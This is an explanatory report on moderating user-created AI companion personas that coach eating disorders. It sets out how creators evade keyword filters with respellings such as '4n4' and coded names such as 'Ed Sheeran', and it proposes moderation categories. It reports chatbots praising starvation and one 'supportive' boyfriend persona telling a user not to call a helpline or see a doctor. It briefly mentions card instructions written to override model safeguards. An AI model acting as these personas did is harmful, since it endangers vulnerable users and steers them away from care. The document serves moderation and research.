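# Moderating User-Created AI Personas When Harmful Content Evades Keyword Filters

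## User-created personas and the eating-disorder characters found among them

Companion and role-play platforms are websites and apps where people exchange written messages with invented personalities. A large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, produces the replies. Users write most of the personalities, and a user-written one is called a persona, or character. Many personas are wizards, pop stars or jealous mafia husbands. Some coach people with eating disorders to eat less, though nobody has counted how many.

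Character.AI, the platform studied in most of the research, forbids content that glorifies eating disorders and has used lists of banned words to help keep it out. Characters that encourage starvation have still appeared there, some under disguised names and others under plain ones. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021, and its platform is now being sold to a new owner in bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

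Estimates of the number of characters on Character.AI differ widely. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), who is suing the company, cites a report of more than 100 million characters by August 2025. The estimates may differ because they were made at different dates or because only one includes private characters. Kieserman's team gathered 5.8 million characters, which they believe is the largest collection to date, so outside researchers have seen only part of the platform.

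### The character card

A person makes a character by filling in a form with a name, tagline, greeting, description, definition, tags and image. Together, these fields define the persona and are called the character card. The greeting is the persona's opening message. Character.AI requires only the name and greeting, and a creator with no technical skill can finish in minutes. The table gives the field limits that Kieserman and colleagues recorded. It also shows where each text appears, based on their findings and those of Lee and Joseph (2026) in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*.

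| Field | Limit | Where other users meet it | Does the model read it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name (required) | 20 characters | Listings and the chat itself | Used in chat, not tested separately |
| Tagline | 50 characters | Beside the name in listings | Yes |
| Greeting (required) | 4,096 characters | First message of a chat | Yes |
| Description | 500 characters | The character's overview page | Yes |
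| Definition | 32,000 characters | Nowhere, if the creator keeps it private | Yes |
| Tags | 5 tags | Categories | Not tested |
| Image | None stated | Icon beside the name | Not tested |

The "yes" entries come from an experiment in which Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character and put its age, 21, in a single field of each. Ten copies had it in the tagline, ten in the description, ten in the greeting and ten in the definition. When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused to answer, so text in any of the four fields reaches the model. Another 50 copies had contradictory ages in different fields. Some fields seemed to take priority over others, though not consistently, and chatbots with more contradictions in their cards were more likely to give an age that appeared in none of the fields.

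Although an age is much simpler than a coaching style, the result suggests that one harmful instruction in one field may be enough to shape a character. Moderators can't rely on harmless text in the other fields to cancel it.

The definition matters most here because it can hold nearly nine-tenths of a card's free text. Creators can hide it from other users, though the platform can still read it. Most creators seem to leave it blank. Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million greetings and found a definition on only 4 percent of the characters in their sample and a long description on 33 percent. The 4 percent figure may be too low because some definitions are hidden. If it is roughly right, the typical persona consists of a name, a tagline and a greeting, and the model generates the rest.

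Other platforms divide the card differently. On JanitorAI, a rival role-play site, the chatbot does not use the public biography, which is only for readers, according to *The Basics*, the company's guide for creators. A separate "personality" box holds most of the information the model uses. A user report or spot check limited to the biography would therefore cover text that doesn't affect the character's replies.

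Once a card is finished, its creator chooses who can find it. Characters on Character.AI are public unless the creator changes the setting. Only the creator can talk to a private character, but the creator can share an unlisted one by link, according to Techopedia. Other users find public characters through the platform's search, and JanitorAI users can search and filter by tag. Users also share links and recommendations outside the platforms. Young people use TikTok to show off characters they have made, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young users engage with Character.AI.

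A character's public page also shows how much it has been used. Kieserman and colleagues collected two measures of this, upvotes and "interactions", which are the total number of messages a character has exchanged with all users. The median character in their full collection had 733 interactions and two upvotes. Characters on a list that the company curated for its site map had a median of about 20,000 interactions, compared with 469 for characters found only through their creators' pages. The data don't show whether the listing made characters popular or the company listed characters that were already popular. Attention is very uneven, and a harmful character with a few thousand interactions is well above the median.

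### Communities, blocklists and disguised words

Long before chatbots, people could look for this kind of coaching in pro-eating-disorder communities, which are online groups that share encouragement or advice for disordered eating, often alongside mutual support. One example is a network of accounts on X described in *Character Flaws* (2025), a study by Graphika, a company that maps online communities. The network has clusters in several languages, and its members often say they joined to feel less alone. Graphika describes these groups as early adopters of tools for building personas.

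The usual defence against these characters is a keyword filter, or blocklist, which blocks or flags text containing listed words. A platform might, for instance, reject any character with "anorexia" in its name. Users get round such filters in two main ways. One is a lexical variant, a respelling of a moderated word that keeps its meaning, such as "4n4" for "ana", itself old online shorthand for anorexia. The other is a coded term, an innocent-looking word or name that insiders use for the moderated subject. Graphika's example is the pop star's name "Ed Sheeran", which commonly stands for eating disorders in these communities, presumably because of the abbreviation "ED".

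Respelled words and coded terms are hard to filter for different reasons. Software can turn the digits in "4n4" back into letters, but the result, "ana", is also an ordinary given name, so blocking it outright would remove many harmless characters. A coded term has no respelling to undo. A character called Ed Sheeran may belong to a fan of the singer, and the name alone isn't enough to tell.

### What Futurism found in 2024

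In November 2024, the technology news site Futurism reported that Character.AI was hosting characters that encouraged anorexia. Its reporters registered as a 16-year-old and talked to several of them. The best known, "4n4 Coach", was publicly described as a weight-loss coach who loved helping people feel great, language common in fitness apps. In its greeting, the chatbot told users it would make them skinny. When the reporters gave a height and weight at the low end of the healthy range and a dangerously low target weight, it encouraged them and recommended an eating and exercise regime that Futurism likened to starvation.

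The character already had more than 13,900 chats. Lee and Joseph treat the displayed number of chats as the interaction count, and Kieserman's team describe interactions as messages exchanged, so 13,900 probably does not mean 13,900 people. One user could account for hundreds. The count is still about 37 times the median of 373 that Lee and Joseph found in a crawl that began in the summer of 2024.

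The reporters used simple keyword searches to find the characters named in the article, all of which were public. A second coach was called "Ana", and its public profile contained the word "anorexic", spelled normally, so disguised spellings explain only part of the failure. Either the company's list lacked the word, perhaps because people in recovery also use it, or the filter did not act on the profile field containing it.

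Some of the other characters that Futurism found would have been harder for any keyword list to catch. Several opened on romantic scenes in which a boyfriend comforts a user who has relapsed. Others advertised expertise in recovery that nobody had checked. One virtual boyfriend had logged over 2,600 chats. Its profile, which a well-meaning creator may have written, offered comfort and support to people struggling with eating disorders. But when the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, the character told them not to, and when they asked about seeing a doctor, it replied that doctors know nothing about eating disorders.

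Character.AI replied through a public-relations firm that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that its safety team moderated them proactively and after user reports, using "industry-standard blocklists and custom blocklists that we regularly expand". The statement also promised additional moderation tools, without naming them. The blocklists had not caught the two coaches, and the company removed them only after a Futurism reporter flagged them by email. It left some other characters from the reporters' list online.

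Kieserman and colleagues, independent researchers who collected their data between April and August 2025, briefly examined the filter. They verified that a basic keyword check on the creation page stops creators from entering things like slurs and profanity. They also found a character on the platform whose card described it as a "pedophile". They reported it, and it was still there several months later. The character had nothing to do with eating disorders, and a single case can't establish how often the check fails. It does show that an undisguised word for a prohibited subject could get past the check, and that a user's report did not reliably lead to removal.

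Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI, filed in January 2026, lists eating disorders among the topics that the state says the company's chatbots have discussed inappropriately, according to Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026).

### Graphika's study of five platforms

Futurism looked at a handful of characters on one platform, while Graphika covered five platforms, chosen by monthly traffic: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Graphika searched for three classes of harmful character (sexualised minors, characters advocating eating disorders or self-harm, and violent extremists), using terms suited to each platform and class. It counted characters that were active on 31 January 2025.

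The researchers also studied the people who make and share the characters. They took the 20,000 most active posts from each of eight Reddit forums and grouped them by meaning, read 4chan archives and public Discord servers, and followed links that accounts in the X network had posted. Studying these communities matters for eating disorders because analysts can find a character shared by link even if its name contains nothing they would think to search for.

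The eating-disorder characters fell into recognisable types. One is the companion, which praises the user's restriction and claims to be restricting too. When an analyst pretended to be on a prolonged fast, a companion replied with delight that they were twins. Characters of this type also used the community's vocabulary, and one defined an insider term when asked, with no other prompting.

The harsh coach gives orders, belittles the user and treats eating as failure. Some versions play a K-pop star or a thin woman who insults the user on request. Community members discussed these coaches more widely than the companions. Graphika found coaches on Character.AI with more than 3,000, 5,000 and 15,000 chats. It also notes that users seek out the strictness because they want the character to enforce discipline on them.

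In the role-play scenario, disordered eating appears within a story. A controlling boyfriend urges the user not to eat as part of the romance, or a celebrity acts as a coach. Some self-harm characters in this group at first talked only about their own injuries and did not encourage the user to do anything. This type is the hardest of the three to moderate, since ordinary fiction also contains illness and controlling boyfriends.

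Graphika describes several kinds of evasion, but not all of its examples involve eating-disorder characters. Its example of altered spelling is a group of characters modelled on Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing a health-insurance executive. These characters often had a misspelled name and relied on the picture to show who they were. Graphika judged that their creators were "almost certainly" avoiding filters, which on its scale means a likelihood of 95 to 99 percent. The name "4n4 Coach" uses the same technique for an eating-disorder character. Graphika did link coded language to eating disorders, through the "Ed Sheeran" characters. It also found people browsing independent catalogues of characters outside the platforms. These catalogues let people get around a platform's ban on searching for "eating disorder", even when the character's card is worded plainly.

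Other techniques in the report, such as instructions written into a character card to override the model's safeguards, came mostly from communities that build sexual characters. Graphika says most of the techniques it lists would work for any kind of persona. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what could happen.

Small companies run many of these sites. Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the study, said in CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that the harmful characters probably resulted more from limited resources and inexperience than from malice, and that moderation and the incentive to moderate varied by platform. Fringe platforms had not improved by June 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and found characters built around self-harm,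 including a popular one looking for a "suicide partner". The sites hosting them often required users only to tick a box to prove their age.

Graphika describes types of eating-disorder characters and gives examples, but no total. By contrast, it counted more than 10,000 sexualised characters presented as minors and reported that no platform had more than 50 extremist characters. The chat counts in its screenshots show that people used particular eating-disorder characters, but not what share of a platform's characters or conversations belongs to this class.

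A total from the same searches would not have helped much, because a keyword search finds only characters that match its terms. Analysts find characters with plain names first. They find those with familiar disguises if they know the disguise, and those under newly coined terms only if somebody links to them. The collection therefore overrepresents characters that a decent blocklist ought to have caught. Futurism's collection has a stronger bias of the same kind because its reporters relied on simple searches. Both collections also describe the platforms before November 2025, when Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat.

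### Why a persona is not a post

Most of what researchers know about moderating pro-eating-disorder content comes from the captions, images and hashtags of social media posts. The text of a post is fixed, so everyone who opens it sees the same words, and a moderator can read all of it.

Character.AI's guide for creators, the *character book*, lists four influences on a character's replies: the card, users' ratings of its earlier replies, any self-description the current user has supplied, and the conversation so far. When a character is published, its conversations with users don't exist yet, and a moderator can see only the card. The guide gives the example of a character built to play a word game, which may go along with the user if the user starts talking about something else. A user could steer an innocent character toward dieting in the same way.

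Creators can tick a box to have the model write a new version of the greeting for each chat, so the opening message a user sees may differ from the one on the card. Kieserman and colleagues note that the cards in their data record how creators want their characters to behave, which may not be how the characters actually behave.

The characters in Futurism's report show how a persona's replies can differ from its card. "4n4 Coach" based its advice on measurements it asked the user for, so its most dangerous sentences may not have appeared in the card at all. The gap was wider for the virtual boyfriend, whose profile promised support but whose replies warned the user against seeing doctors. Kendrin Sonneville, a University of Michigan professor who studies eating disorder prevention, read Futurism's transcripts and said the dose seemed "really high" because the conversation continues and is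 tailored to what the person wants to know. She added that nobody had yet studied the effects of such messages in chatbot form very well. Her concern rests on older research into pro-anorexia content, which links exposure to worse body image and more disordered eating.

A persona's behavior also depends on the underlying model, so a character card that one model refuses to play could produce a starvation coach on another. OpenCharacter, one of the small platforms in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's report, let users connect models of their choice, including some without safety training. Its developer said those models would "pretty much say anything".

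The authorship of that output is disputed. The Kentucky Attorney General argues in a lawsuit that a chatbot's replies are the company's own product because the company controls the model, its training and its filters. On that view, Section 230, the United States law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would not cover the replies. If a court accepted this argument, Character.AI would be legally responsible for text that its moderators could not have read in advance.

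## What happened when platforms banned eating-disorder hashtags

Internet companies were removing pro-eating-disorder content two decades before Character.AI existed. In July 2001 an American charity, the National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders, asked Yahoo's chief executive to take down the pro-anorexia websites it hosted. Time's *Anorexia Goes High Tech* reported that 21 of an estimated 115 were gone four days later, although a Yahoo spokeswoman denied that the request was the reason. Site owners adapted by choosing new names. Once Yahoo and MSN were taking down such sites wherever they appeared, most of those left had innocent-sounding addresses, the Mail & Guardian reported.

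In February 2012, HuffPost's *THE HUNGER BLOGS* described teenagers on Tumblr who shared "thinspiration", pictures and slogans meant to motivate extreme weight loss. Within about ten weeks, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram all announced new rules. According to Time's *Tumblr Bans Pro-Eating Disorder and Other Self-Harm Blogs*, Tumblr's staff considered leaving the blogs up with a warning but decided to prohibit them. Pinterest changed its rules in March but did little to enforce them for months, and the material became more popular there, presumably in part because bloggers had moved over from Tumblr. Instagram threatened to disable, without warning, any account that urged people to embrace an eating disorder. It still allowed talk of recovery and support, according to The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags and bans accounts that glorify self-harm like cutting* (2012).

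To enforce a rule like that, a company needs something software can act on. Hashtags, which users add to their own posts so that strangers can find them, were convenient. Gerrard (2018) argues in *Beyond the hashtag* that platforms settled on them because users had already sorted their own posts, while software at the time was unreliable at judging pictures.

Instagram restricted hashtags in two ways, with bans and advisories. People could still add a banned hashtag to a post, but searching for it returned nothing. An advisory left the search working but showed a warning with a link to help before the results. Tumblr used similar warnings and blocked no searches. Neither measure deleted any posts.

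### 17 hashtags and their 672 respellings

The best-known study of what users did next is *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, by Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), a team led from Georgia Tech. Instagram returned no results for many of the banned tags, so in late 2014 the team started from nine eating-disorder tags that Instagram had left alone. They gathered posts with those tags for 30 days and picked out the 222 most popular tags related to disordered eating. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a follow-up study of the same data, gives these details. The wider collection had 6.5 million posts, which the team narrowed by dropping tags about recovery and tags that were too general, such as "fat".

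Instagram had banned or put an advisory on 17 of the remaining tags. The final dataset held about 2.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014, each with at least one of those tags or a variant.

The researchers counted any respelling that kept a moderated tag's meaning as a lexical variant, and linked each one to its original by hand. They found 672 variants, an average of almost 40 per moderated tag. "Thighgap" had 107 and "anorexia" had 99, together nearly a third of the total, according to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*.

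The 672 figure counts related spellings in use, based on a broad definition of "variant." BuzzFeed's examples for "anorexia" include "anorexic" and its French equivalent, ordinary words that people might use without trying to evade a filter, so the number of spellings invented to get around Instagram's filter is probably smaller.

"People pretty much stopped using the banned terms," Chancellor said in Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*, but they respelled them to stay in touch. Over time, the respellings moved further from the original words. Posts with respelled tags drew about 15 percent more comments and 30 percent more likes than posts with the original tags, and they dealt more often with self-harm, loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

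Some later writers have overstated these results. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of deleted comments on Reddit, says the variants were used more often than the old tags. In the Instagram data, that was true for only four of the 17.

### Whether the bans made things worse

Georgia Tech's press office wrote in its headline announcing the study that banning words "makes it worse". Munmun De Choudhury, a co-author, thought Instagram should stop making tags unsearchable. The paper itself, however, did not attribute the extra likes and comments to the ban. It also disclaimed a causal link for the self-harm finding, which the researchers could not explain.

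They were right to be cautious because the study had no control group. To show that moderation raised engagement, researchers would need to compare the moderated tags, over the same years, with similar tags that Instagram didn't moderate. Without that comparison, several other explanations are possible.

Instagram's growth could by itself have raised the number of likes on posts with variant hashtags. The app went from 1 million users to 15 million in 2011, according to BuzzFeed. Users coined most variants after the original tags, when more people were around to like a post.

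Another possible explanation is that the ban changed who used which tag. Suppose 100 posts share one tag. Casual users wrote 80 of them, which get 10 likes each, and committed community members wrote the other 20, which get 13 each. After a ban, only the committed members respell the tag. Posts with the variant now average 13 likes and posts with the original average 10, a gap of 30 percent, even though no post has gained any likes. The same sorting could explain the self-harm finding, since people who are more unwell may be more determined to find one another.

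The figures also combine all 17 tags, although some were banned and others only carried an advisory. People have little reason to hide when they can still search for a tag. The team collected its posts in late 2014, so the data excludes anything that Instagram or users had already deleted.

De Choudhury did suggest how the ban could have done harm. Before it, a search turned up only the tag a person had typed. Afterwards, it turned up dozens of similar tags, each leading to more posts. Hannah Coombs, who used Instagram as a teenager with anorexia, similarly told BuzzFeed that there were suddenly hundreds of tags instead of a couple, and that the material was as easy to find as before. Her account is plausible, but it is one person's memory, and it is better evidence that the ban failed than that it backfired.

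Some evidence also supports moderation. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared three platforms with different policies. Twitter did little about eating-disorder content, TikTok blocked searches for words such as "ana" and showed people mental health resources, and Reddit had closed its pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018. Among 2.6 million tweets, the researchers found openly pro-anorexia tags, closely linked to tags glorifying self-harm, and groups of users who mostly reposted one another. Discussion on TikTok and Reddit leaned more toward recovery and mixed more with mainstream topics.

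The comparison probably makes TikTok look better than it is. The TikTok sample had only 14,816 videos, and the team analysed the accompanying text but not the videos themselves. They also searched TikTok and Twitter with the same list of known terms. Such a search misses the people who are best at avoiding those terms on a platform that blocks them. Even so, the open clusters on Twitter are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving the tags alone would have been safer.

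Lerman's team also found that respelling a word is weak evidence of bad intent. Posts under TikTok's filter-dodging tags scored higher for toxicity than posts under mainstream tags, but some of the misspelled tags led to videos about recovery, whose makers may have been trying to get past the same filter. The toxicity score also picks up swearing and insults, so on Twitter it flagged people who were angrily criticising pro-anorexia accounts. On a character platform that rejects the word "anorexia", someone writing a recovery companion has the same reason to respell it as someone writing a starvation coach.

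Users still get around platforms' blocks on search terms. In June 2025, after European regulators complained, TikTok blocked searches for "SkinnyTok" and began directing people who typed it to an eating-disorder charity, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025). Marie Claire noted that a respelled tag quickly replaced it.

That September, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that a teen test account could find anorexia-related content on Instagram by searching for a blocked two-word phrase without the space. He had also seen internal documents in which safety staff warned that Meta, Instagram's owner, had failed to maintain its automated detectors for eating-disorder and self-harm content. Meta said it had since fixed its search restrictions by combining a newly automated system with human input. According to PBS, Meta later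 announced that it would block a wider set of terms for teenagers, including misspellings.

The missing space reflects poor maintenance. Any filter that ignores spaces would have caught it, so the case shows little about how well a maintained filter could work. Gerrard's study examines a problem that maintaining a hashtag list would not fix.

### People who stopped using hashtags

To see the posts that hashtag studies miss, Gerrard, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and explored both apps on a phone. Instagram restricted hashtag searches for pro-eating-disorder terms, but searching for people with the same terms still brought up accounts that had them in their names or biographies. She identified 96 relevant accounts, 74 of them public, and over two weeks coded 1,612 of the public accounts' posts by hand. On Tumblr she followed nine terms,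 let the site recommend blogs to her, and coded 20 posts from each of 50 blogs.

Only 779 of the 2,612 posts, or 30 percent, had a hashtag. The share was 35 percent on Instagram and 22 percent on Tumblr. Even a list of banned hashtags that included every variant would have missed the remaining posts.

It's less clear how much of this was evasion. Many people never use hashtags, and Gerrard had no count from before 2012 or from ordinary accounts for comparison. She found the Instagram accounts she studied through a plain pro-eating-disorder term in their profiles. These users left such clues out of most of their posts but kept one in the biography. Her Instagram search could not find people who left out every textual clue, although she writes in a shorter essay, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, that users now avoid hashtags and other textual clues.

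Filtering can differ between the fields of a character card, as it did between Instagram's search boxes. A platform can check names carefully and still miss the same word in a profile, as may have happened with "Ana", the coach persona Futurism reported on.

Members who didn't use tags recognised one another by other signs. Some listed target weights in their biographies, and many posted bleached or black-and-white photographs in a style that other members knew. Fitness accounts list weights too, so a reader has to know which numbers are dangerous. Gerrard says she needed a long time to learn the signs, whereas a paid moderator has a few seconds for each post.

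Many biographies also had what Gerrard calls disclaimers of denial, such as a statement that the owner was "not pro-anything". She reads them partly as messages to moderators. Some owners may have meant them, since these communities include people with mixed feelings about recovery. But a disclaimer is easy to write whether or not it is sincere, so one on a character card shouldn't count for much, especially since the virtual boyfriend that Futurism reported on also had a reassuring profile.

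Personas now supply some of what people asked for in these communities. Gerrard describes users who advertised for a partner to encourage them to get sicker, and others who asked for cruel comments to stop them eating. Graphika found chatbots playing both roles, as the companion and the harsh coach. On Instagram, users had to post these requests where strangers could read them, so moderators had a chance to see them too. A persona can fill either role in a private chat, and the user only has to find it.

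### Recommendations that worked against the bans

Platforms also undermined their own restrictions by recommending related content. When Gerrard followed the term "bulimia" on Tumblr, the app displayed a public service announcement and, beneath it, a cheerful message saying "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard". Pinterest emailed her almost every day with suggested pictures and topics, and matched her with another user. On Instagram, she saved posts without their owners being able to see that she had done so, and the Explore page began to show her similar ones. She had not posted or liked anything, or followed any users.

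This was one researcher with a handful of accounts, but others have found the same thing. After a watchdog group's test accounts followed a single account associated with eating disorders, Instagram began recommending similar ones, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* described watching one TikTok video and then constantly seeing more like it. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, cite an estimate that TikTok delivers over 4,000 percent more pro-eating-disorder videos to people with eating disorders than to people without them. In 2025, researchers testing Instagram's teen accounts also found that the search box completed search terms that promoted eating disorders, according to BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still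 show suicide content, study claims*.

Gerrard concludes that a hashtag ban mainly protects people who are curious but not yet involved, because they still rely on search. People already in the community get the content from their feeds and never see the warning. If she is right, a ban could keep some newcomers away without changing activity among existing members, and a study that counts likes on members' posts would miss that benefit.

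The same split probably applies to characters. Blocking "anorexia" in a platform's search would hinder a teenager who types the word out of curiosity, but not one who follows a friend's link or a "similar characters" list, if the platform has one.

### Respelling, substitution and no telltale words

Put together, these studies suggest three levels of evasion, and each is harder for a word filter than the one before.

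Lexical variants such as "4n4" are respellings of banned hashtags. Moderators can add new spellings to a list as they find them, but the list will always be a little out of date.

People replace banned terms with coded ones such as "Ed Sheeran". Shaveet and colleagues point out that people choose these terms because platforms can't block them without also blocking harmless posts. Moderators can find new coded terms by looking for words that keep appearing beside known ones.

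Content at the third level contains no telltale words. Shaveet and colleagues imagine a video that comes close to this. It shows an empty bowl, with the name of a meal as on-screen text, while a slow song plays about wanting a perfect body. Each element is harmless alone, but together their meaning is plain to a human viewer. The video also has a coded hashtag, though most viewers in the community would understand it without one. Among characters, the nearest equivalent is Graphika's controlling boyfriend, whose card might describe him only as possessive.

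A reviewer who knows the community can at least watch such a video and judge it. The boyfriend's card gives a reviewer much less to go on, because the model hasn't generated his dialogue yet.

Shaveet and colleagues describe users moving through these levels in order, as platforms ban first the original word and then its respellings. That fits the hashtag years, but website owners were already using innocent names during Yahoo's early removals, long before the respelled hashtags, so users can skip a level. A platform that gets very good at undoing respellings should expect more coded names.

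### Why first names defeat simple matching

The usual way to catch respellings is to measure a word's edit distance from words on the blocklist, which is the smallest number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other. The 2017 follow-up on the Instagram data used a distance between each variant and its original to measure how much the spelling had changed. A filter can use edit distance to flag any word within, say, two changes of a listed one.

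Turning "4n4" into "ana" takes two changes, one for each digit, so a filter that tolerates small spelling changes must allow at least two to catch it. The table shows the other effects of allowing two changes and compares this approach with a simpler rule that turns digits back into letters and then looks for an exact match.

| Name | Changes from "ana" | Flagged at a threshold of two? | Exact match once digits become letters? |
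| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4n4 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ana | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Anna | 1 | Yes | No |
| Eva | 2 | Yes | No |
| Ian | 2 | Yes | No |
| anatips | 4 | No | No |
| anaaaaa | 4 | No | No |

The two-change threshold catches "4n4", but it also catches Anna, Eva and Ian. (Deleting the "I" from Ian and adding an "a" at the end gives "ana".) Converting digits to letters is clearly the better rule for this kind of respelling because it catches "4n4" without flagging those three names, though it still flags every harmless Ana. Since the conversion makes "4n4" and "Ana" identical, a filter should also record the original spelling. Writing "4n4" takes some effort, which is modest evidence that the user is hiding something, although gamers also write names in digits for fun.

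The last two rows show a different weakness, which is that edit distance doesn't measure meaning. "Anatips" and "anaaaaa" are both four changes from "ana", but the first labels posts about tips and the second is the old label with its last letter drawn out. Raising the threshold to four would include them, but it would also include every name of four letters or fewer. Collapsing repeated letters would turn "anaaaaa" back into "ana", but it would also turn "Anna" into "Ana".

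Short words cause most of this trouble. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings of English letters, exactly 2,000, or more than one in nine, are within two changes of "ana". For an eight-letter word such as "anorexia", fewer than one in ten million strings of the same length are that close. Edit distance therefore works reasonably well for the long clinical words but poorly for the shorthand. Real names probably come that close to "ana" even more often than random strings do, because so many are short and end in "a".

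Like "Ana", the other main shorthand terms in these communities are first names, "Mia" for bulimia and "Ed" for eating disorder. "Ed" is the worst of the three for approximate matching because every two-letter name is within two changes of it, as are Ted, Ned and Fred. Searching for the letters anywhere in a name is no better, because "ana" occurs in Diana and Montana, "mia" in Miami, and "ed" in Edward, "married" and "obsessed". The last two words probably appear on many romance characters. Matching only whole words avoids those errors but misses "anatips".

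Hashtags had some of these collisions too, but a hashtag is optional and usually names a topic, whereas every character has a name, usually that of a real or invented person. Mistaken blocks also have different effects. When TikTok blocks a search for "ana", somebody looking for a friend called Ana sees a page of mental health resources and has to find her another way, but if a character platform rejects the name at creation, nobody can give a character that name.

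As a hypothetical example, if one in 2,000 of the 18 million characters that Kieserman and colleagues reported were called Ana, there would be 9,000 Anas. If 90 of them were eating-disorder coaches, a filter that flags the name would catch all 90, but 99 percent of the characters it flagged would be harmless. Requiring a second sign, such as "coach" in the name or weight loss in the greeting, would remove most of the false alarms but miss any coach whose creator had left those words out.

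## Deciding which characters break the rules

Character.AI forbids content that "glorifies" eating disorders, and social media companies have long banned "promoting" them. A reviewer can't tell from either word what to do with a character card that mentions anorexia. Gerrard argues that when platforms drew a line between promoting and supporting eating disorders in 2012, they misread the communities it was meant for. She writes that some people call themselves "pro" to reject medical language, others to find company, and only a minority to encourage harm. Pinterest published a sample image it considered acceptable because the image focused on nutrition and fitness. Gerrard asks whether the same slender body would still be acceptable without the caption about fit meals.

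The harm also depends on the user. For *From Symptoms to Systems*, Winecoff and Klyman (2025) interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates about the risks of generative AI for people with eating disorders. One clinician pointed out that a doughnut may be a poor breakfast for somebody with diabetes but the healthiest choice for somebody with anorexia. The experts disagreed on whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful.

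Winecoff and Klyman's interviews produced seven categories of risk: generalised diet advice, encouragement of disordered behaviour, help with hiding symptoms, thinspiration, reinforcement of negative self-beliefs, excessive focus on the body, and stereotypes about who gets ill. These are all reasonable concerns, but banning everything on the list would ban every fitness trainer on the platform. Existing safety categories tend to be too narrow. Winecoff and Klyman note that many of them include eating disorders under "self-harm", and that one industry benchmark explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image.

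A moderator reading a character card can't know who will open the chat, so the rule has to depend on what the creator set the character up to do.

### Four kinds of character, and a hard case

The clearest violation is a character that directs or rewards disordered eating by ordering the user to eat less, punishing them for eating or praising them for not eating. Graphika's harsh coaches and admiring companions are both in this category. Praise alone breaks the rules, even if the character never suggests a method. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorted simulated chatbot replies by the harm they did, and one group of 4,583 consisted largely of replies that encouraged control over food and celebrated avoiding meals.

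A character can also romanticise an eating disorder without telling anyone to do anything, if its creator presents the illness as beautiful, as proof of discipline or as a way to be loved. This is the ordinary meaning of "glorify", and a ban should cover it.

Fiction about a character who has an eating disorder, or who lives with somebody who does, can be allowed even when it is grim, as long as the story doesn't present the illness as something to want.

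Characters that support recovery should also stay. They encourage the user to eat, accept treatment or just get through a bad evening. Erin McAweeney, who worked on Graphika's study, told Teen Vogue that her searches for eating-disorder terms also turned up such chatbots. A ban on the topic would therefore remove them along with the coaches.

The hard case is a character that calls itself supportive but discourages professional help, as the virtual boyfriend described by Futurism did. Reviewers should treat this as directing disordered eating, however kind the rest of the card is, because keeping somebody away from treatment helps the illness continue. A character can still complain about treatment, as plenty of people in recovery do after seeing a bad doctor, as long as it doesn't tell the user to avoid getting help.

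### What removals cost people with eating disorders

The best evidence on the harm an overbroad rule can do comes from Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020), in *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*. They interviewed 20 adults, 17 of them women, aged 18 to 57, who had experience of an eating disorder and had lost content on social media or other online communities. Some were in recovery, some were relapsing, and some belonged to pro-eating-disorder communities. The researchers also observed these online spaces for two years, collected 6,223 Instagram posts, and followed what happened after Reddit banned r/ProED and related forums in November 2018.

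Platforms had removed posts, accounts and entire communities. Most participants had no other copy of their writing. Two of them compared their posts to a diary, and one, whom the researchers call Andrea, had reread hers during recovery to check that her obsessive thoughts were becoming less frequent. Another participant, Grace, was posting about regaining weight when Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin.

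Other losses were social. When Tumblr deleted her blog, Dani lost the few people who told her she wasn't alone, and she said she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. After Reddit banned r/ProED, a former member who had been trying to recover wrote that they felt like purging. Members also lost a shared archive of advice for days when eating felt impossible. Some communities carried "harm reduction" material, meant to limit physical damage in people who can't or won't stop yet. One participant, Christy, credited it with preventing worse damage to her teeth.

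Appeals rarely worked. Grace was the only participant who got her Instagram account back, on condition that she delete the offending posts and stop making similar ones. Sasha opened a new account "instantly" and posted milder material. Christy stopped posting thinspiration and saved it privately. Feuston and colleagues consider this self-censorship a harm, but it also meant fewer people saw Christy's thinspiration.

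The study recruited only people who had lost content, so the interviews can't show how common these losses are or whether removals helped anyone else. The researchers are also open about their sympathies, describing the banned Reddit forums as a form of activism. Still, the accounts are specific, and removing Grace's selfie was clearly a mistake under any reading of the rules.

Deleting a starvation coach destroys nobody's record of their own illness, because a persona isn't a diary. Users of a deleted recovery companion could lose something closer to what Dani lost, though nobody seems to have interviewed them.

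### What exposure does to people

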